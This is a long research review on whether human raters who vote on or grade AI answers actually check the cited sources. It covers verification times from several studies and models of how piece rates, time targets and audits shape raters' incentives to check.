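The two versions did about equally well over 544 votes. The version with search won 143, the version without it won 156, and the rest were ties. But for requests to look up a fact, voters preferred the version with search (p = 0.012). The researchers attributed this to precise figures, dates and names, which voters could appreciate without any citation. On Search Arena, such details usually come with citations, so part of the apparent appeal of citations may be the appeal of the details.

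Voters also seem to have responded to the kind of website cited. After adjustment for the number of citations, answers that cited technical sites, blogs and forums, or social media did slightly better, and those that cited Wikipedia did slightly worse. In one example, the losing answer to a question about sports news cited Wikipedia, while the winner cited a news outlet with more recent information. Voters could have preferred the fresher answer without opening either source or even noticing where it came from.

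### When researchers vote

*SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a site where researchers ask scientific questions and vote between two answers that cite papers. The first voters were 102 graduate students in engineering, healthcare, the natural sciences, and the humanities and social sciences. Each had published at least two peer-reviewed papers and attended an hour of training. The site later opened to the public, and the paper analyses 20,832 votes.

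To study the citations, Zhao and colleagues randomly sampled 3,000 votes and used OpenAI's o4-mini to compare what each answer claimed about a paper with text from the paper itself. They then fitted the same kind of regression as for Search Arena and got a very different result.

| Feature of the answer | Coefficient on Search Arena | Coefficient on SciArena |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.334 | 0.141 |
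| Number of citations | 0.209 | 0.039 |
| Supporting citations | 0.29 | 0.155 |
| Irrelevant citations | 0.27 | −0.154, together with contradicting ones |
| Contradicting citations | Not significant | Counted with irrelevant ones |

On SciArena, an answer with one unit more supporting citations than an equally strong rival should win about 54% of the time. With one unit more irrelevant or contradicting citations, it should win about 46% of the time. Chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference, because the gap between the two coefficients is 0.31 and, by the same rough calculation as before, 3,000 votes leave a margin of about ±0.1 around it.

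The contrast with Search Arena is less clear than it looks in the table, because Zhao and colleagues counted irrelevant and contradicting citations together. Perhaps the researchers who voted disliked contradictions but were indifferent to irrelevant sources. The two studies also used different models to label citations, one working from web pages and the other from scientific papers.

Still, researchers did tend to reject answers with bad citations. They may have opened the papers, but they could also have rejected these answers without doing so. SciArena's citations give an author and a year, such as "Wei et al. 2023a", and someone who works in the field may know what that paper found. An answer that misreports a paper is also more likely to say something false, and a researcher who recognises the false claim may vote against the answer without looking at the citation.

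The analysis of failures on SciArena has the same limit. Zhao and colleagues examined 100 cases in which voters had rejected both answers or preferred another model's answer to a top-ranked model's. Conflict with the cited papers was one of the five common faults they found. Some rejected answers therefore misused their sources, but the analysis does not show that voters rejected them for that reason.

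### Agreement doesn't show checking

Zhao and colleagues present strong evidence that the votes are consistent. A second expert from a closely related field judged the same 400 pairs and agreed with the first 82% of the time. Voters who judged a pair again at least two weeks later gave the same verdict 94% of the time. These figures show stable preferences, but raters who all skip the sources may also agree very often if they all like clear prose and familiar terms.

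The researchers also reviewed 150 votes from the wider scientific community. They couldn't judge 17 because they didn't know the subject well enough. Of the other 133, they considered 98 clearly reasonable, 23 debatable and 12 wrong. Reading the cited papers carefully might have settled some of the 17, so even this review seems to have depended heavily on what the reviewers already knew.

### Fewer citations from more sources

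Hou and colleagues reanalysed 12,249 SciArena votes that had a clear winner and at least one citation in each answer. They used a mixed-effects model, a regression that lets effects vary between groups, here pairs of AI systems, academic subjects and types of question. This reduces the risk of concluding that voters prefer a way of citing sources when they actually prefer the system that uses it. The model's ranking of systems closely matched SciArena's, with a rank correlation of 0.92.

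Their model includes both the number of citations and the variety of sources. They measured variety by entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of the answer's citations that go to source i. An answer that cites eight sources once each has an entropy of 3 bits. If five of its eight citations go to one source and three other sources get one each, the entropy falls to about 1.5 bits.

An answer that led by one standard deviation in variety was 1.8 percentage points more likely to win, while one that led by one standard deviation in number of citations was 3.5 points less likely. The model also controlled for answer length, the age of the cited papers and how much of each answer's content was missing from the other.

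The 3.5-point drop associated with more citations applies when the extra citations add no new sources, because the model holds variety constant. For example, an answer that cites four papers once each and one that cites the same four papers three times each both have an entropy of 2 bits, but the second has twelve citations instead of four. Voters may have found the repetition cluttered, and the drop doesn't show that they dislike well-sourced answers. Zhao and colleagues' count included citations that brought in new papers, which helps to explain why they found a small positive effect of citation count on the same platform.

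Voters could see both features on the page. Hou and colleagues report that the raters had access to the cited papers, but they may not have opened them. None of the variables in this analysis measures whether a paper supports the claim. Four language models that judged the same pairs without access to the sources also favoured more variety, by 5.2 to 7.5 points, so a preference for varied sources can arise without any checking.

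The other dataset that met their needs, ResearchQA, offers a small test of attention to citations. In 169 comparisons, raters from a group of 31 PhD-level annotators chose between answers from two AI systems. Most answers had numbered citations and a reference list at the end, but the two sometimes didn't match. A "[7]" in the text might have no seventh entry in the list, or the list might contain a source the text never cited. An answer with one standard deviation more of these mismatches was 10.1 percentage points less likely to win.

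This suggests that experts look at citations, or at least dislike answers with visibly broken ones. But a rater can spot a missing entry by scrolling to the end of the answer, and that wouldn't reveal a citation to a real but irrelevant paper. The size of the effect is also uncertain because there were so few comparisons.

### When a longer list wins

Experts sometimes prefer more citations. *OmniScientist* (2025) describes a system for automating research and a voting site called ScienceArena, which is separate from SciArena. The site invites PhD students and faculty members to vote between anonymous outputs. Among the site's literature reviews, those with more citations consistently did better, even when they discussed each source only briefly. When the citation counts were far apart, the effect was almost decisive.

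The site's developers call this a visual bias, in which voters take many citation markers as a sign of expertise and effort. They report that reviews that discussed a smaller number of important papers in depth often lost to reviews with longer lists. Voters also favoured reviews that spread their citations evenly over the paragraphs. The analysis gives examples but no coefficients or vote counts, so it doesn't show how large the effect is or how much of it comes from length.

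A preference for more citations can also be reasonable when voters compare literature reviews, because a review is supposed to cover the field. *OmniScientist* shows an example of a losing review with only five citations. A voter could soundly reject it for missing most of the literature without opening any of the papers it cites. There is less reason to count citations when the question is how a particular protein folds.

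SciArena's design also leaves less room for this kind of advantage. Both systems receive the same 30 excerpts from papers, so neither can win by finding more material. On Search Arena, the systems ran their own searches and could return very different amounts. SciArena's software also removes bold type and bullet points, and moves citations to the ends of sentences or clauses. These differences, rather than the voters, may explain some of the gap between the platforms.

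### Expertise can replace checking, up to a point

SciArena provides the best evidence that raters respond to whether a citation is correct. But its raters are also the ones most able to judge a claim without opening the source, so it is hard to tell whether they checked the citation or relied on what they already knew. A chemist who rejects an answer about catalysts would cast the same vote whether they had read the cited paper five minutes earlier, five years earlier, or never.

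Contractors often judge answers outside their own field. A contractor who doesn't know the subject can't recognise a paper from its author and year, and is unlikely to spot a subtle falsehood. Unless the task supplies an extract, as WebGPT and GopherCite did, that contractor has to open the source to find out whether it backs the claim. Without opening it, they can judge only how many citations there are, which sites they come from and whether they match the reference list. Pay and time limits also affect how contractors work, so even if someone measured how often SciArena's researchers open sources, the result would be a poor guide to how often contractors do.

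A better test would give some raters an answer with its correct citations and others the same text with irrelevant ones, so that any difference in votes would come from the citations. Ding and colleagues did something similar with ordinary readers, whose trust rose less when the citations were random. Miroyan and colleagues describe their findings as correlations and call for more controlled studies. They did randomise citation style on Search Arena, showing some answers in the provider's own style and others in a standard format, but this made no significant difference to the votes.

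## How long does it take to check a claim against its source?

A rater who doesn't know a subject has to rely on the source. The time a person takes to check one claim against its source is called verification time. Measured averages range from 9 seconds, when the rater sees the claim next to the few words meant to support it, to about three minutes, when the rater has up to ten web pages to look through.

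Much of this gap comes from how much of the work somebody has already done for the rater. Once a rater has noticed a citation, the time has three parts:

verification time = opening + finding the passage + comparing.

If the right table from the 140-page Marrowby report is already on the screen, the rater only has to compare the claim with it. No study described here times the three parts separately. But each task left different parts to the rater, so the total times give some idea of how long each part takes.

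### When the cited text is already on the screen

Guan (2026), in *Attributable by Construction*, came close to timing only the comparison of a claim with its source text. The study covered three systems that summarise groups of news articles and cite them in different ways. One cited whole passages, averaging 95 tokens per claim (a token is a word or part of a word). Another cited shorter stretches, averaging 34 tokens. The third, Guan's own system CAMS, splits each article into single claims, stores the exact words behind each one and writes the summary from those claims. Its citations averaged 22 tokens.

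Three graduate students in computational linguistics each judged 765 claims, 255 from each system. The screen showed each claim above the cited text, without the rest of the article. The rater marked the claim as fully, partly or not supported by that text, and software recorded the time from when the claim appeared to when the rater answered.

Raters took an average of 31 seconds per claim with cited passages, 14 seconds with the shorter stretches and 9 seconds with CAMS. The medians, which a few long pauses can't distort, were 27, 13 and 8 seconds. Guan mixed the three systems' claims together and varied their order between raters, so practice probably doesn't explain the gap. Raters were paid by the hour, at $30, because paying per claim would have rewarded speed, which the study was measuring.

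The length of the cited text could account for most of the difference. Raters took about a third of a second per token with the passages and about 0.4 seconds with the other two kinds of citation. These rates are rough because the lengths are averages over a much larger set of summaries. But Guan also acknowledges that the drop from 14 to 9 seconds may come from the shorter citations rather than from splitting the articles into claims.

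The quality of the citations may also have affected checking time, because raters can stop reading once they find the supporting words. Raters found full support for 68% of the claims with cited passages, 82% of those with shorter stretches and 89% of those from CAMS.

Even the 31 seconds leaves out much of an ordinary check. In one story about a drug recall, the passage-citing system wrote that patients should consult their doctors, but the three paragraphs it cited didn't contain this advice, which came from another article. Under Guan's rules, a rater would judge only the cited paragraphs. A rater with the whole page open might read further, or try the other articles, before giving up.

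The timings also leave out work between judgements. At the average speeds, 765 judgements take about 3.8 hours, but each student worked for about six hours. Some of the remaining time went on instructions and 20 practice claims. Guan also excluded 14 items that took more than two minutes because that suggested an interruption, though some may have been hard.

### When the rater has to open the sources

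In Liu and colleagues' 2023 audit of AI search engines, raters did the whole check themselves as part of a three-step task. They first read the answer with its citations hidden and scored its fluency and usefulness. They then removed any sentences that didn't need a citation, such as a question to the user. In the last step, they compared the remaining sentences with the cited pages and copied out the supporting text.

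The three steps took about four minutes for an answer with at least one citation, and the researchers paid $1.00 for it. They paid $0.38 for an answer without citations. Both rates were meant to come to $15 an hour, which implies that an answer without citations took about a minute and a half. Citations therefore added roughly two and a half minutes per answer. This estimate covers every citation in the answer, so it isn't a time per claim.

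Participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment with Theta, the invented AI system, spent about a minute longer on a question when they clicked a source. This is another rough estimate of how long a check takes. It includes loading and reading the page, but participants may have clicked sources on questions that would have taken them longer anyway.

The task was more demanding in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, 2026). Three professional annotators in Japan judged claims from AI answers to questions about misleading information that had circulated on Japanese social media. For each claim, they read the question and the full answer, then went through up to ten web pages in a fixed order until they could decide whether the claim was true. They also recorded the page they used, copied the relevant passage and marked how important the claim was to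 the question. The 5,856 judgements took 294 person-hours, or about three minutes each.

These pages came from a web search, not from the AI's own citations, so the raters were judging whether a claim was true. There was no guarantee that any of the pages would settle the question. In the final dataset, 29% of claims are labeled "not enough information", and for those a rater presumably had to look through all the pages. With an average of 9.4 pages per claim, three minutes allows about 19 seconds per page, which is enough to skim a page but rarely to read it.

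Checking a single claim on its own might take longer. The answers contained 11.3 claims on average, so a rater who had read an answer for one claim already knew it when judging the next. Pages also came up more than once. The lists had room for about 18,000 pages but contained only 10,011 different ones. Because documents of dozens of pages would have made the work too expensive, Niwa and colleagues also left out PDFs, which would have excluded the Marrowby report.

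### When the rater has to find a source

In *CoVERT* (Mohr, Wührl and Klinger, 2022), raters looked for sources themselves. The researchers collected 300 tweets that made medical claims about COVID-19 and recruited 78 students through Prolific, asking for at least an undergraduate degree in biomedicine, biology, medicine or a related subject. Each rater searched Google for evidence on ten tweets, decided whether the evidence confirmed or refuted each claim, and supplied a link and an extract.

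Raters took an average of 25 minutes and 38 seconds to check a set of ten tweets, or about 2.6 minutes per tweet, including the time spent reading the instructions. The instructions told them to mark a claim as unverifiable if they had found nothing after two minutes of searching, so the average may understate how long a thorough search would take.

Of the raters timed here, these students are the closest to experts in the subject they were judging. Their training could have made them quicker, since a biologist doesn't have to look up basic terms. It could also have slowed them down by making them notice problems others would miss. Mohr and colleagues had no comparison group without this training, so their timings can't show which effect was larger. They also don't show how long a practising doctor would need, let alone a lawyer checking a court ruling.

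Two or more raters linked to the same page for only 78 of the 300 tweets. In five of those cases, raters disagreed about whether the page confirmed or refuted the claim, including a claim that COVID-19 can cause hearing problems, ringing in the ears and dizziness. Comparing a claim with its source could be hard even after raters had found the right page.

### What raters learned from the extra minutes

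Liu and colleagues had raters judge the same answers before and after seeing the citations. Before seeing them, the raters gave the answers an average of 4.50 out of 5 for usefulness. Afterwards, they found that on average only 51.5% of sentences had full support from their citations, and only 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to, a measure called citation precision.

The answers date from February and March 2023, so the results say little about today's systems.

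| System | Usefulness, out of 5 | Citations that supported their sentence | Sentences with full support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 4.34 | 89.5% | 58.7% |
| NeevaAI | 4.48 | 72.0% | 67.6% |
| Perplexity | 4.56 | 72.7% | 68.7% |
| YouChat | 4.62 | 63.6% | 11.1% |

Liu and colleagues report a nearly perfect inverse correlation (−0.96) between usefulness and citation precision. The system with the most accurate citations scored lowest for usefulness, and the one with the least accurate citations scored highest. But the correlation rests on only four systems. Without Bing Chat, it weakens to about −0.78, which could easily be chance with three data points. The usefulness scores also differ by less than a third of a point.

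The researchers suggest that copying explains the pattern. A web page almost always supports a sentence copied from it, but that sentence may not answer the question. When asked whether cooperation or competition guides the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied statements about biological evolution. The citations were accurate, but most of the material was irrelevant.

The first step did not reveal the citation problems to raters. A rater who stopped there would have ranked YouChat first on average, without learning that only about one in nine of its sentences was fully supported.

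YouChat's results also show a problem with timing whole answers. Raters have no source to open for a sentence without a citation, so an answer with few citations can be quick to check. A short verification time for the whole answer might therefore mean that evidence is missing rather than easy to assess.

### Allowing for fast and slow raters

Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024), in *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, avoid this problem by timing one cited sentence at a time. They also propose a way to adjust for differences between raters:

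relative time = the rater's time on a sentence / the same rater's average time on sentences from quoted answers.

Quoted answers are mostly word-for-word quotations joined by a few linking words. They are a convenient baseline because the rater mainly has to confirm that the quotations keep their original meaning.

Suppose Ana takes 20 seconds to check a quoted sentence and 40 seconds to check a reworded one, while Ben takes 45 and 90. If Ana checked only reworded sentences and Ben only quoted ones, the average would be 40 seconds for reworded sentences and 45 for quoted ones, so reworded sentences would seem faster to check. Dividing each person's time for a reworded sentence by their own baseline, the time they take for a quoted one, gives a relative time of 2 for both, which shows that reworded sentences take twice as long.

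Worledge and colleagues used this measure with 31 Mechanical Turk workers, who judged several kinds of answers to 480 questions. Sentences that paraphrased the quotations took over 40% longer to check than the quotations themselves. The slowest sentences to check took about three times as long as the quotations. GPT-4 had written these without retrieved sources, and Google software then looked for pages to cite.

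Raters probably spent part of the extra time reading more citations. The slowest sentences averaged 3.14 citations, compared with 1.19 for quoted sentences. But the number of citations can't explain all of the extra time, because Google's Gemini gave only one citation per cited sentence and its sentences still took longer to check than the quoted and paraphrased ones. Raters also spent longer on sentences that their citations didn't fully support, but even among fully supported sentences, the more freely written ones took longer. Rewording therefore seems to make it harder to compare a sentence with its source.

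Raters also get faster with practice. Worledge and colleagues note that Rashkin and colleagues saw this in their own study, perhaps because the raters had become more familiar with the task. A new rater has to work out what counts as support and how to use the screen, but these decisions take less thought after a few dozen claims. Knowing the sources helps too, so Worledge and colleagues never had the same person check citations in two versions of an answer to the same question. Raters may also speed up by checking less carefully, especially if their pay encourages it, and we can't separate this from skill using timings alone.

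Dividing by a baseline corrects for practice only if the baseline sentences are spread through the study. Suppose practice cuts a rater's time per sentence from 40 to 20 seconds for every kind of sentence. If the quoted sentences, which serve as the baseline, all come at the end, the earlier sentences will seem to take twice as long even though they were no harder. Worledge and colleagues therefore proposed timing the baseline task alongside the others.

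Relative time also doesn't show how many seconds a check took. A rater who goes from one second to three has the same relative time as one who goes from 30 seconds to 90, although the first has probably not read the source. Relative times from different studies can be combined only if the baseline is the same. Guan's passages took 3.4 times as long as the shortest citations, largely because the cited text was longer. Worledge and colleagues found a similar, threefold difference, but theirs involved rewording and extra citations.

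### Why the times don't fit on one scale

The table lists the absolute times by how much work the task left to the rater.

| Source | What the rater had to do | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Guan, CAMS | Compare a claim with about 22 tokens | 9 seconds per claim |
| Guan, shorter stretches | Compare a claim with about 34 tokens | 14 seconds per claim |
| Guan, passages | Find the relevant words in about 95 tokens and compare | 31 seconds per claim |
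| Liu and colleagues | Rate the answer, then check all its citations | About 4 minutes per answer |
| Niwa and colleagues | Look through up to ten pages and decide whether the claim is true | About 3 minutes per claim |
| Mohr and colleagues | Search the web for evidence and decide whether the claim is true | About 2.6 minutes per tweet |

The times don't rise steadily down the table. The students who had to find their own sources took less time per item than the professionals who received a list of pages. But the students could give up after two minutes, and they didn't have to read a long AI answer or judge how important each claim was, so the difference doesn't show that searching the web is quicker than using a prepared list.

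The longest time in the table, four minutes per answer, covers checking several sentences and citations as well as scoring the answer's fluency and usefulness. It can't be converted into a time per claim without the number of citations in each answer.

The researchers also measured time differently. Guan timed each judgement and removed long pauses. Niwa and colleagues divided the total hours by the number of judgements, while Mohr and colleagues took the time for a set of ten, including the time for instructions, and divided it by ten. Guan's timed judgements averaged 18 seconds, but dividing each student's six hours by 765 claims would have given an average of about 28 seconds.

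The raters, languages and subjects also differed. Researchers would need to give every group the same baseline set of claims to separate the effect of the task from the effect of the people. The existing figures suggest, roughly, that comparing a claim with a short extract takes seconds, while finding the evidence in a set of web pages can take minutes.

### Checking an answer with twelve claims

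These differences add up over a full answer. Suppose an answer makes 12 cited claims, close to the average of 11.3 that Niwa and colleagues found. In a preference comparison, the rater would have two such answers to check, or 24 claims.

| Time per claim | One answer | Two answers |
|---|---|---|
| 9 seconds | 1.8 minutes | 3.6 minutes |
| 14 seconds | 2.8 minutes | 5.6 minutes |
| 31 seconds | 6.2 minutes | 12.4 minutes |
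| 3 minutes | 36 minutes | 72 minutes |

At three minutes per claim, a rater would need more than an hour to check the 24 claims in a comparison that produces a single verdict. Niwa and colleagues paid about $2.50 per judgement, so 24 judgements would cost about $60.

Shorter citations could save much of the rater's time, but CAMS took about 65 seconds longer than the passage-citing system to produce a summary and cost about eight times as much to run. If a rater checked all 12 claims, CAMS would save them 4.4 minutes. Guan estimates that the time saved exceeds the extra computing time once a reader checks about three claims.

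The times in the first three rows are probably too low for raters who have to open the sources themselves. If opening each source and scrolling to the right part took 15 seconds, that would add three minutes per answer. The time in the last row may be too high for an answer with good citations, because the rater wouldn't have to look through ten pages for each claim. Several claims may also cite the same page, so a rater who has opened the Marrowby report for one claim can use it for the next.

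Raters can also save time by checking only some of the claims. Suppose three of the 12 citations don't support their claims, which is close to the average rate Liu and colleagues found in 2023. A rater who checks two at random has a 45% chance of finding at least one of them. Checking six raises the chance to 91% and takes about three minutes at 31 seconds per citation, or 18 minutes at three minutes per citation.

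That may be enough to show that an answer has a problem. It is less useful for choosing between two answers, since both may contain unsupported citations. To be sure that one answer has three unsupported citations and the other has two, the rater would have to check nearly all 24 citations.

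## Why does checking fall when raters are timed or paid by the item?

Some raters have three to five minutes for an answer whose citations could take longer than that to check. Others have no deadline but earn a fixed sum for each item, so every minute they spend on a source lowers their hourly pay. It is hard to establish whether raters check less because of these pressures, since most of the evidence is testimony from workers, who describe their deadlines in much more detail than how they handled the citations.

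### When does a check pay?

Suppose a check takes c minutes and each minute is worth w dollars to the rater. The check then costs the rater w·c. In return, it protects the rater from getting caught after approving a flawed answer. That can happen only if the answer has a flaw, which has probability p, and somebody audits the item, which has probability a. If getting caught costs the rater L dollars, checking pays when

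a · p · L > w · c.

A rater who earns $15 an hour makes $0.25 a minute. If an answer has 12 cited claims and each takes 31 seconds to check, Guan's average for raters who had the cited passage on screen, checking the answer takes 6.2 minutes and costs the rater $1.55. If one answer in five has a flaw and the company audits one item in 50, a rater who never checks would be caught on 0.4% of items, or one in 250. L must therefore exceed $1.55 / 0.004, or about $390.

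These inputs are illustrative. The wage and checking time resemble figures from real studies, but the flaw rate and audit rate are invented, and changing any input can change the result substantially.

| Change to the example | L must exceed |
|---|---|
| None | $388 |
| Short extracts on screen, 9 seconds per claim | $113 |
| Several web pages to look through, 3 minutes per claim | $2,250 |
| The company audits one item in 10 | $78 |
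| Only one answer in 100 has a flaw | $7,750 |

Withholding the fee for a bad rating would penalize a rater far less than the $390 needed to make checking worthwhile, but the threat of losing work could be enough. AWU-CWA, a union of Alphabet workers, and TechEquity, an advocacy group, surveyed 160 data workers between April and July 2025. The median respondent earned $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $435. At that wage, $390 is about 26 hours' pay, so if one missed flaw led to a week's suspension without pay, the rater would do better to check.

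In the survey, 31% of respondents said a company had suspended them, and 88% of those received no pay while suspended. The survey doesn't show how often a missed error was the reason. Many workers would struggle to estimate L, since 86% described the standards for staying in good standing as somewhat or very unclear.

Doubling the wage also doubles the cost of the check, so the threshold stays at c / (a·p), or 1,550 minutes of working time, whatever the rater earns. A raise encourages checking only if it makes the job harder to replace. A rater who earns $30 an hour but could earn only $15 elsewhere has more to lose by getting caught.

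The calculation also assumes that a rater who checks will find the flaw. If checking reveals only half of the flaws, L has to double to $775. A rate that low is plausible, because participants who opened sources in Kim and colleagues' experiment still usually accepted the wrong answers. Difficult material makes flaws even harder to find. In a pilot study, *On the Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Human Problem-Solving* (2025), 86.4% of participants said they could verify the AI's output on simple problems and 68.2% said so on difficult ones. Participants were judging their own ability, so the true figures could be lower.

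Checking only a few citations reduces the time spent and the chance of finding an error by the same proportion. If one of the 12 claims is wrong, a rater who checks one claim at random spends a twelfth of the time and has a twelfth of the chance of finding the error, so L must still exceed $388 for that check to be worthwhile.

The model leaves out conscience, habit and fatigue, and it assumes that raters calmly estimate their odds of dismissal. Conscience alone could reverse the result, since a rater willing to give up $1.55 to do an item properly would check even without an audit. Habit could do the same for people like the 45 participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment who clicked on a source every time. Fatigue makes checking less likely because reading gets harder as the day goes on. A rater afraid of losing the job may act as if the company audited every item.

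### How a piece rate changes the cost of a minute

Under a piece rate, a company pays for each finished item, however long it took. The rater's hourly earnings are then

hourly earnings = 60 × fee / minutes per item.

Liu and colleagues paid raters $1.00 for each answer with citations. At that rate, a rater who takes four minutes per answer earns $15 an hour, and one who takes one minute earns $60. A rater who spends one minute reading the answer and another 6.2 minutes checking it earns $8.33 an hour.

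Given these numbers, $0.25 a minute may be too low a value for w, because a minute spent checking costs the rater what they could have earned on other items. If skimming an item takes one minute, the rater loses $1.00 for each minute of checking, so the 6.2-minute check costs $6.20 and L must exceed $1,550. Checking therefore costs a rater most on the tasks that are easiest to rush. A preference comparison is very easy to rush because it takes one click to finish. Liu and colleagues' raters had to copy out the sentences that supported each claim, which made it hard to earn $1.00 in a minute.

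This argument applies only when another item is available. When the queue is empty, a rater loses almost nothing by spending an extra minute on the current item, and empty queues are common. In the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 66% of respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% of all respondents said they were paid for that time.

Scarce work can also make raters hurry. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes a communications specialist, whom it calls Victoria, who worked on a project for a leading AI laboratory. The client cut the time for each task and withheld pay when workers overran, while the number of people on the project tripled. New tasks disappeared within seconds. Victoria went from billing 20 hours a week to three hours in her last two weeks. A worker in this situation might finish quickly to be free for the next task,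 or might bill as much time as she could for the one she had. The article doesn't say which Victoria did.

Unpaid time also lowers the hourly pay from piece work. *Quantifying the Invisible Labor in Crowd Work* (2021) used software, rather than workers' own accounts, to record how 100 Mechanical Turk workers spent their time over 40,903 tasks. The median worker earned $3.76 an hour counting only time on tasks, but $2.83 when time spent searching for tasks, writing to clients and managing payments was included. The software didn't test whether the workers did their tasks carefully, and few of the tasks are likely to have involved AI answers in 2021.

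Not all raters work this way. According to SOMO, a Dutch research organisation, Clickworker, Mercor and Scale AI run platforms where people work per task or per project, while Appen, TELUS Digital and Sama typically employ or contract workers to serve a client. Google's best-known raters in the US work for GlobalLogic, an outsourcing firm owned by Hitachi, and earn an hourly wage, so the $15-to-$60 comparison doesn't apply to them. The Alphabet Workers Union's *GlobalLogic Pay Parity Letter* reports a survey by the workers that found average hourly pay of $17.47 for generalists and $21.85 for "super raters", who usually have advanced degrees.

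### How a timer changes hourly pay

A rater paid by the hour with no time target loses no pay by checking. In the model, w is then zero, so even a small penalty for a missed flaw makes checking worthwhile if we ignore the effort. A time target can make checking reduce pay again. The Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung's *How is Data Work for AI Counted (and accounted for)* names average handling time, or how long workers take per task, as one of the most widely used metrics in data work.

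In the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 69% of respondents had to meet what their employers called average estimated times. More than half of this group felt the times were often too short to do the task accurately. The two organisations advertised the survey on social media and through workers' networks, and both want better conditions for data workers. People with complaints were probably more likely to answer, so the percentages may not hold for data workers in general.

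Some interviewed respondents said they also lost pay when they went over the estimated time. A worker for Telus, a company that supplies raters to Google, described having five minutes to review a video that might last three hours. If the review took ten minutes, the worker said, Telus paid for five. At $14 an hour, a rate other Telus workers mentioned, that would cut the effective wage to $7 an hour. A former worker on Outlier, a platform owned by Scale AI, said that tasks on some projects expired when the allotted time ran out and paid nothing, even after an hour's work.

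The table applies these arrangements to the same 6.2-minute check.

| Pay arrangement | What the check costs the rater |
|---|---|
| By the hour, with no time target | No pay |
| By the hour, with a time target | No immediate pay, but a slower record |
| By the hour, after the paid time has run out | $1.55 at $15 an hour |
| $1.00 per item, when other work would earn $15 an hour | $1.55 |
| $1.00 per item, when the rater could skim one item a minute | $6.20 |
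| $1.00 per item, when the check makes the item expire | The value of the time, plus the $1.00 fee |

A slow record can matter more than the pay for any one item. Software can time every item, while a person has to audit the quality. In the original example, a rater who skips all checks gets caught once in 250 items, but one who overruns shows up as slow every time. If each overrun costs the rater S dollars on average, through lost fees or a greater risk of dismissal, checking pays only when

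a · p · L > w · c + S.

With S at $1.00, L must exceed about $640 instead of $390.

A very short time limit can make a full check impossible, whatever the penalty. In three minutes, a rater could check five claims at 31 seconds each and have 25 seconds left to read the answer. If one of the 12 claims were wrong, the rater would have a 42% chance of checking it. A five-minute limit would allow nine checks, with 21 seconds left over, and raise that chance to 75%.

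Setting one time for a whole class of tasks is also a problem. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026), a conceptual paper about researchers who work with AI, argues that the time needed to evaluate an output depends on how new the contribution is, what evidence exists, how much the evaluator knows and what would follow from a mistake, and can't be judged from the output's length. Five minutes might be plenty for an answer about a film's release date and far too little for an equally long answer about drug interactions. Raters who have to meet the same time estimate for both have more reason to skip checks on the drug answer.

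### Why rare flaws make checking harder to sustain

As AI answers improve, raters are less likely to find a flaw each time they check. In the example, L must exceed $388 when one answer in five has a flaw, $1,550 when one in 20 does and $7,750 when one in 100 does. A company that kept its audits and penalties the same while its model improved would give raters less reason to check, even though the remaining errors might be the most serious.

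Raters don't know how often answers have flaws, so they estimate it from experience. If one answer in five has a flaw, a rater who carefully checks 20 answers has only about a 1% chance of finding nothing. If one in 100 has a flaw, the chance is 82%. Most raters would then find no errors in their first 20 answers, and could reasonably conclude that checking was a waste of time.

Accuracy targets may do little to make raters check sources. Workers on Google projects have described a 97% target, including a GlobalLogic worker in Texas whom AWU-CWA and TechEquity interviewed about rating AI responses. Suppose the score measured only how often raters correctly judged whether an answer contained unsupported claims. If a fifth of the audited answers were flawed, a rater who approved everything without reading would score 80%. The same rater would meet the 97% target if only 3% were flawed. Companies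 can make flaws more common in the audited set than in the real work by adding unannounced gold items, which are tasks with a known answer.

### Experiments on the costs and benefits of checking

People respond to signs that an answer may be wrong (p in the model). In Villavicencio and colleagues' medical experiment, participants who saw the diagram with uncertainty scores searched the web for 33.9% of questions when the AI was wrong and 15.7% when it was right. Their odds of clicking a link were also about half as high when the AI was right. The diagram reduced checking overall but directed more of the remaining checking to wrong answers.

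*Alignment Debt* (2025), a survey, similarly reports that people who had run into more kinds of trouble with AI tools were also more likely to say they compared the tools' output with an outside source. Bad experiences may have taught them to check, or checking may have led them to discover more trouble. The survey relied on self-reports, and its respondents were AI users rather than raters.

Trust may work in the opposite direction by lowering a person's estimate of p. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), participants judged AI answers, 70% of which were correct. Some had only a PDF to check them against, while others had one of two automated tools that supplied supporting information. People who trusted the AI more accepted more of its answers, with a correlation of 0.57. Participants also judged answers faster with either tool than with the PDF. The difference was medium-sized for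 one tool (d = 0.62, or about 0.6 standard deviations) and large for the other (d = 0.98). Because judging the answers was the participants' task, the experiment doesn't show whether faster checking leads people to check when they could skip it.

In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied what people do when they can't check everything. They gave 18 people aged 18 to 26 long AI answers to prepare for a teammate, with exactly five checks per answer. For each check, participants could open a Wikipedia page, ask a language model or rely on what they knew. When each sentence had a simple confidence label, a check took an average of 3.5 minutes from choosing an action to saving the result. That is longer than the shortest deadline Google's raters have reported for a whole answer, though the study's participants also had to write down their reasons.

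With the simple labels, participants also wasted an average of 1.75 of their five checks on statements that contained no error. U-Lens, the researchers' own tool, listed the most doubtful details and explained what might be wrong with each. It cut the average number of wasted checks to 0.13 and the time per check to about 2.7 minutes. In the model's terms, it lowered c and raised p. Participants judged 72.5% of the checked statements correctly with U-Lens, up from 62.5% with the simple labels, but with so few people the difference wasn't significant. Since everyone had to use all five checks, the study can't show how many they would have skipped to save time.

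People have a strong reason to check when they bear the consequences of a missed error themselves. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) describes an experiment in which people supervised an AI agent through tasks of 8 to 16 steps. Each participant confirmed the agent's work only at the end in some tasks, and at intermediate points chosen by the researchers' model in others. The intermediate checks reduced average task time by 13.5%, or about 36 seconds, because people had less work to diagnose and redo.

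Nearly all of the benefit of intermediate checks came when the agent went wrong early, where they cut task time by about 29%. When it went wrong late, they made the task 4.5% longer. A rater who misses an unsupported citation has nothing to redo. They submit the verdict and take the next item, while the company or its users are left with the error. Raters therefore lack the benefit found in the experiment, because catching an error saves them no time.

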